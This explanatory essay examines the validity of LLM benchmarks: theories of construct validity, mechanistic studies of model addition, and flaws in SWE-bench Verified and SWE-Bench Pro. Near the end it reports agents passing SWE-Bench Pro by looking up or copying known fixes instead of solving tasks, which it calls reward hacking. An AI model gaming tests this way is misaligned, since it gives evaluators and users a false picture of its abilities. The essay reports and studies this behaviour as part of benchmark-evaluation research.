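In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) defends the network view for language models. He argues that the causal view demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than merely behave as if it did. Supporters of the causal view could point to mechanisms found inside models, but he objects that the known ones are too narrow to be mechanisms for reasoning. His examples include representations of Paris and the Golden Gate Bridge, and Kantamneni and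 Tegmark's work on addition.

He considers two responses that supporters of the causal view could give. They could say that without a real attribute there is nothing to measure, but then nobody could use capability terms for models, even though these terms help people predict what models do. Or they could equate a capability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so they would be left with a web of relations, which is the network view.

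Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's view offers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a network. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is a broad capability made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. Benchmark makers would test each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check that it correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the correlations did not fit this pattern, he would usually suspect the benchmarks before the theory.

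### Replies to the objection about narrow mechanisms

One reply is that addition is supposed to be narrow. Validating an addition benchmark requires a mechanism for addition, even though that mechanism is no use in validating a reasoning benchmark. If nobody has found a mechanism for reasoning, supporters of the causal view can say that the validity of reasoning benchmarks is still unproven, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't make their view false.

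Some mechanisms are also less narrow than Freiesleben's examples. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder better. This mechanism is a step in a diagnosis, but the case was a textbook one. In a case of possible heart failure, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against another.

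The network view is also hard to apply to language models. In a population of models with a strong general factor, reasoning scores would probably correlate with working memory scores, as the theory predicts, whatever the tests measured. They would probably also correlate with emotional intelligence scores, contrary to the theory. Both correlations might result from the wide range of models in the sample rather than from the benchmarks or the theory.

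A network can also fail to show a difference in process. If one model has memorised the answers to all 10,000 two-digit sums and another can add, they get the same score, and no correlation based on that score can distinguish them. A supporter of the network view could include a test with three-digit numbers, which would separate them, but the reason for including it would be a suspicion about how the first model gets its answers.

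The evidence on addition also falls short of the causal standard. Interventions show that certain features cause the answers within one model, whereas benchmarks compare different models. To satisfy Borsboom and colleagues' second condition, researchers would have to show that Llama 3.1 beats GPT-J by 17.5 points because its adding mechanism is better, rather than for some other reason, such as handling the prompt better. Kantamneni and Tegmark did find that added instructions improved the results considerably.

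Freiesleben mentions a proposal to treat the three views as complementary, and the addition case supports it. The mechanism explains the model's answers, but someone still has to decide which other tasks should depend on it and what the score is for.

### Does an unfamiliar method make the score invalid?

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses "mechanistic substitution" for cases in which a model produces its answers by a different process from the one assumed in interpreting its score. His example is a model that agrees with "I feel anxious in social situations" because such words tend to occur together in text. Anxiety in people involves a response to threat, so the model's questionnaire score doesn't measure anxiety.

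Whether Haiku's method counts as substitution depends on which claim we make about the model. The evidence is against the claim that it carries as schoolchildren do, which assumes a particular process. The claim that it can add two-digit numbers doesn't assume any process, because a sum is correct however it is found. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, so interpreting their score for that range and their prompts doesn't require generalising from a sample.

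Lin also mentions Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's involuntary movements. Haiku's method is unfamiliar, but it depends on the numbers, and Hans's was invalid because it didn't. Lin recommends defining "computational analogs" of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. For addition, the analog could be any process that derives the sum from the numbers over a stated range.

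The method used to add short numbers affects whether the skill extends to longer ones. A child who can carry can add ten-digit numbers by repeating the same step, so a teacher can reasonably infer the second skill from the first. Combining a rough estimate with a last digit doesn't extend in this way, because it leaves the middle digits of a long number undetermined. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, with a sharp break at 100.

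### Longer numbers

Long sums are also hard because models write the answer from left to right. For example, 4,999,999,999 + 5,000,000,000 is 9,999,999,999, but adding 1 more makes it 10,000,000,000, which changes every digit. A person adding on paper starts at the right and works out each carry exactly before using it. A model that answers without showing its working has to compute the carry into the first digit before it has written any of the digits to the right.

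Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes one digit at a time. They propose that the model has an accurate sum of the digits in the current column, but only an estimate of what the columns to the right will contribute. They call the true contribution the carry potential. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so the carry potential is 151/100 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

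If the estimate has random noise with standard deviation σ, the model gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. The probability is

P(error) = Q(δ / σ) + Q((1 − δ) / σ)

where δ is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point and Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than x standard deviations above its mean. Errors should therefore be common when the carry potential is near 1 or 2 and rare near 1.5. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, with σ at about 0.05, and the curve explained 80% of the variation in error rates.

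The prediction differs sharply from what we would expect from carrying. The table compares two made-up sums and assumes they have the same noise as the ten-digit sums, though shorter sums may well have less.

| | 123 + 392 + 136 | 123 + 392 + 184 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 651 | 699 |
| Carries with the school method | 2 | 1 |
| Carry potential at the hundreds digit | 1.51 | 1.99 |
| Predicted chance of a wrong hundreds digit | Almost 0% | 42% |

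Wen and colleagues also found that pushing the model's internal state towards that of a higher carry changed the digit it wrote, and that a smaller push was enough when the state was already near a boundary. They then trained small classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from the internal state, and used them to correct the model's answers. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one made 96.0% of digits correct, compared with 90.5% when they replaced the estimated column sum instead, so the carry is the weaker part.

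Noise near whole numbers may not explain all the errors. For random numbers, the formula with σ = 0.05 predicts that about 4% of digits will be wrong, but the model got nearly 14% wrong before correction. The gap could also arise if that experiment used unusually hard cases. The researchers say they have not traced the complete mechanism. The way the model splits numbers into tokens is unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen3 gives every digit its own token, although Lin notes that arithmetic failures often come from such splitting.

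Nobody has shown that Haiku makes the same errors on long numbers, and a model that writes out its working or uses a calculator could avoid them. But pairs of sums like the two in the table would test any model's claim to have carried, without access to its internals. The sum 123 + 392 + 184 should be slightly easier than the other for a person who carries, but harder for a model that estimates the carry.

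## SWE-bench Verified: passing the tests and fixing the software

A bug in a program usually has several correct fixes, so a coding benchmark can't just compare a model's answer with a stored one. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard measure of progress in AI coding, runs tests on the repaired program instead. Researchers have gathered evidence about this benchmark from both solution processes and score relations.

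### An issue, a repository and hidden tests

Each of the benchmark's 500 items starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. In one item, from the web framework Django, the issue is that a username can end in an invisible line break. The developers fixed it by replacing `$` in two lines of code with `\Z`, which doesn't allow a line break at the end.

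The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set already passed on the old code and is run again to check whether the patch broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

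OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 items, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the benchmark measures the ability to "solve real-world software issues". As part of its safety framework, OpenAI also used such tasks to judge how far a model could act on its own.

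By February 2026 the best reported score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70%, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each item. They found that 59.4% of these items had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for a person.

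In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes over details that the issue never mentioned. In an item from the project Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for more than the issue described. One item from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single problem, but its tests check three because the developers had fixed all three at once. A further 5.1% had other faults.

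The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited items that o3 struggled with. It amounts to 82 flawed items, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 items that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of all items were flawed. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If no model could pass those 82 items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the best reported score. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had information missing from the issues.

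### Signs that models had seen the fixes

One of those items, also from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every item, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced details of some fixes that they could only have known from training. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the item's ID, produced the username fix, including the `\Z`.

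Such examples prove that the models had seen some of the items, but not how many, or how much this raised their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed a model each issue piece by piece, without the code, and human judges checked its responses for details it had not yet been given. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the items, and parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

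*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from outside the benchmark. The 76% figure probably includes good guesses, since an issue often hints at which file contains the bug.

To estimate the effect on scores, Chen and colleagues altered the projects so that they worked as before but looked unfamiliar. They renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. In the two models whose steps they analysed, more than 80% of the additional steps on the altered projects went into exploring the code.

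The alterations might simply have made the tasks harder. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that developers had created after the model's release, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This is limited evidence against that explanation, because a sample of 110 can barely detect a loss like the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the same model lost about a quarter of its score. The same proportional loss here would have meant four or five fewer than the 19 tasks it solved.

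Familiarity with a project isn't necessarily a fault in the measurement either, since a developer who knows Django well also finds bugs in it sooner. Knowing the names in Django's code is part of the skill if the benchmark is meant to measure fixing bugs in popular projects. If it is meant to measure work on a company's private code, that knowledge is what Messick called irrelevant easiness. Remembering the fix itself isn't part of the skill in either case.

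### Errors in opposite directions

Tests that reject correct fixes lower a model's score, and contamination raises it. Suppose that 16% of the items reject every correct fix that lacks some unstated detail. Model A can fix 70% of bugs without help, and it remembers the original fixes, including the hidden details, for 30% of the items. Model B can fix 80% and remembers none. If the remembered items are a random selection, the scores are

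A: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.84 × 0.70 = 71%

B: 0.84 × 0.80 = 67%

Model A scores higher than Model B, although B is the better model. A's score almost exactly matches its real ability, but only because faulty tests lower it about as much as contamination raises it. Repairing the tests would raise A to 79% and B to 80%. Removing the contamination instead would lower A to 59% and leave B at 67%. Either change would put B ahead, because remembered details help more when the tests are faulty.

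Tests can also accept a patch that doesn't fully work, which raises scores. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find such tests, since it covered items that a model had often failed.

### Ranking models on a contaminated benchmark

Contamination does less harm to a ranking if it raises all the scores by similar amounts. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tested this on the public leaderboard. They first checked whether a model could complete distinctive snippets of a project's code, a sign that the project was in its training data. Then they checked whether the fix for each item was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, and counted the item as contaminated if it was. This left 149 or 174 clean items, depending on the model.

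On the clean items, the ten highest-ranked entries lost between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original scores. Their order stayed the same apart from two ties. However, seven of the ten used Claude 4 models, so their contamination was probably similar.

The losses also overstate the effect of contamination, because the clean items are harder. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 14% of the 174 clean items but 8% of the full set. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7% on the clean items. It would have fallen to 76.3% even if its success rate for tasks of each length had stayed the same, so the harder mix accounts for about 60% of the loss.

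Among the best entries for each model, the loss fell from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benchmark still reflects real improvement despite inflated scores.

SWE-bench Verified can't rank the leading entries precisely. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 134 leaderboard entries. The best two each solved 396 items. The top ten all solved the same 285 items and all failed another 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguish them. The reliability of the scores was 0.994 across all the entries but 0.475 among the top ten. In the top thirty, no entry differed significantly from the one directly below it.

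The scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search files, edit code and run programs. Across nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 items. An entry's score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, although readers usually credit the model.

### How agents reached a passing patch

A model that works through many such steps is called an agent, and the record of its steps is a transcript. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts from eight models. For each item, they combined the steps of several successful runs into a reference. They then scored every other run on how well it matched the reference and on whether it moved sensibly from exploring the code to changing it and testing the change.

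Of 1,136 passing runs, 20.2% were classed as ideal, 69.1% as solid and 10.7% as lucky. Lucky runs, for example, repeated failed edits or never checked the result. The lucky share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Ranking the eight models by process instead of pass rate moved some by up to five places.

"Lucky" may be too harsh, since programmers also use trial and error, and a messy run can end in a good patch. Scoring a run against other successful runs may also penalise a sound but unusual approach.

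A larger problem is that a tidy transcript can be a sign of memory. A model that remembers the fix can go straight to the right file, make a small change and test it, which is close to an ideal run. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent fixed a Django bug in 37 steps, but needed 217 to reach the same patch after the researchers disguised the project. The longer transcript is better evidence that the agent worked out the fix, even though it looks worse.

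### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers decide which changes enter it, so their decisions are a natural external criterion for a benchmark of real software issues. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them who had written which patch.

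The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Its published averages imply that the models passed the tests on 57.6% of the issues and that maintainers would have accepted 22.7% of their patches. The adjusted acceptance rate is 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4%, which is 24.2 points below the test pass rate.

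The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Using those two values instead gives gaps of roughly 16 and 30 points, both still considerable.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed some faults they should have caught. Others worked but were wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. This second group shows construct underrepresentation, because the tests check only what the code does, while maintainers also have to read and change it for years. More tests of the same kind would catch more of the broken patches but not the badly written ones.

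The part of the construct that the tests miss may also affect how models rank. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models, at 39 minutes, when success meant passing the tests, but tied for last, at 2 minutes, when maintainers judged success. METR also found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. METR considers these estimates unstable, and five models are too few to calculate a useful correlation.

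METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have solved many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

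One of METR's results seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. When the maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and METR had not chosen the issues at random. The two reviews also used different standards, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject a fix that worked, while the maintainers asked whether they would want the fix in their project.

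The maintainers could not have discovered the contamination, because a model that remembered the original fix word for word would submit a patch the project had already accepted, and its high acceptance rate would look like skill. OpenAI's evidence about tests and memory could not have shown that maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass the tests.

### Repairs and successors

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark from Scale AI. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

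A score of 80.3% would be impossible if 30% of the tasks rejected every fair attempt. But some of the broken tasks instead have tests that check too little. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem more often than any other, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Agents also passed by looking up the known fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An AI auditor read transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful runs had done this instead of working out the fix. This is contamination during the test rather than during training. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The fall is much smaller than 63% of the passes, so the model could evidently pass most of those tasks without looking up the fix, though it may have remembered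 some fixes from training.

Two groups have since repaired SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) relies on an expert audit of every task. It also describes a parallel project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which refines 102 tasks and blocks access to the sites that host the fixes. With access blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

Other successors are designed to measure what the tests leave out. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* combines tests with measures of code quality based on each project's own practices. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for the benchmark, with grading rules for faults that would make a maintainer reject a patch. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.5%.

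These scores don't agree well with Epoch AI's software engineering scale, on which Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, possibly because Pigott chose tasks that current leading models found difficult, which puts any model used in the selection at a disadvantage. The two measures may also cover different parts of software engineering. We can't tell from the overall scores which explanation is right.

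As of late 2026, neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro is a trusted measure of the leading models. None of the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' current index is a SWE-bench test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Companies kept publishing scores on these benchmarks into 2026, sometimes with warnings about memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from Claude Opus 4.7's results.

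Companies also report results on private benchmarks. These are harder to contaminate, but outsiders can't check them for faulty tests. Ganhotra wants every published score, including those from private benchmarks, to come with a record of how reviewers checked the tasks, what they removed and which hidden requirements remain. Pigott's compromise is to publish 24 of the 100 tasks with their graders and keep the other 76 secret.
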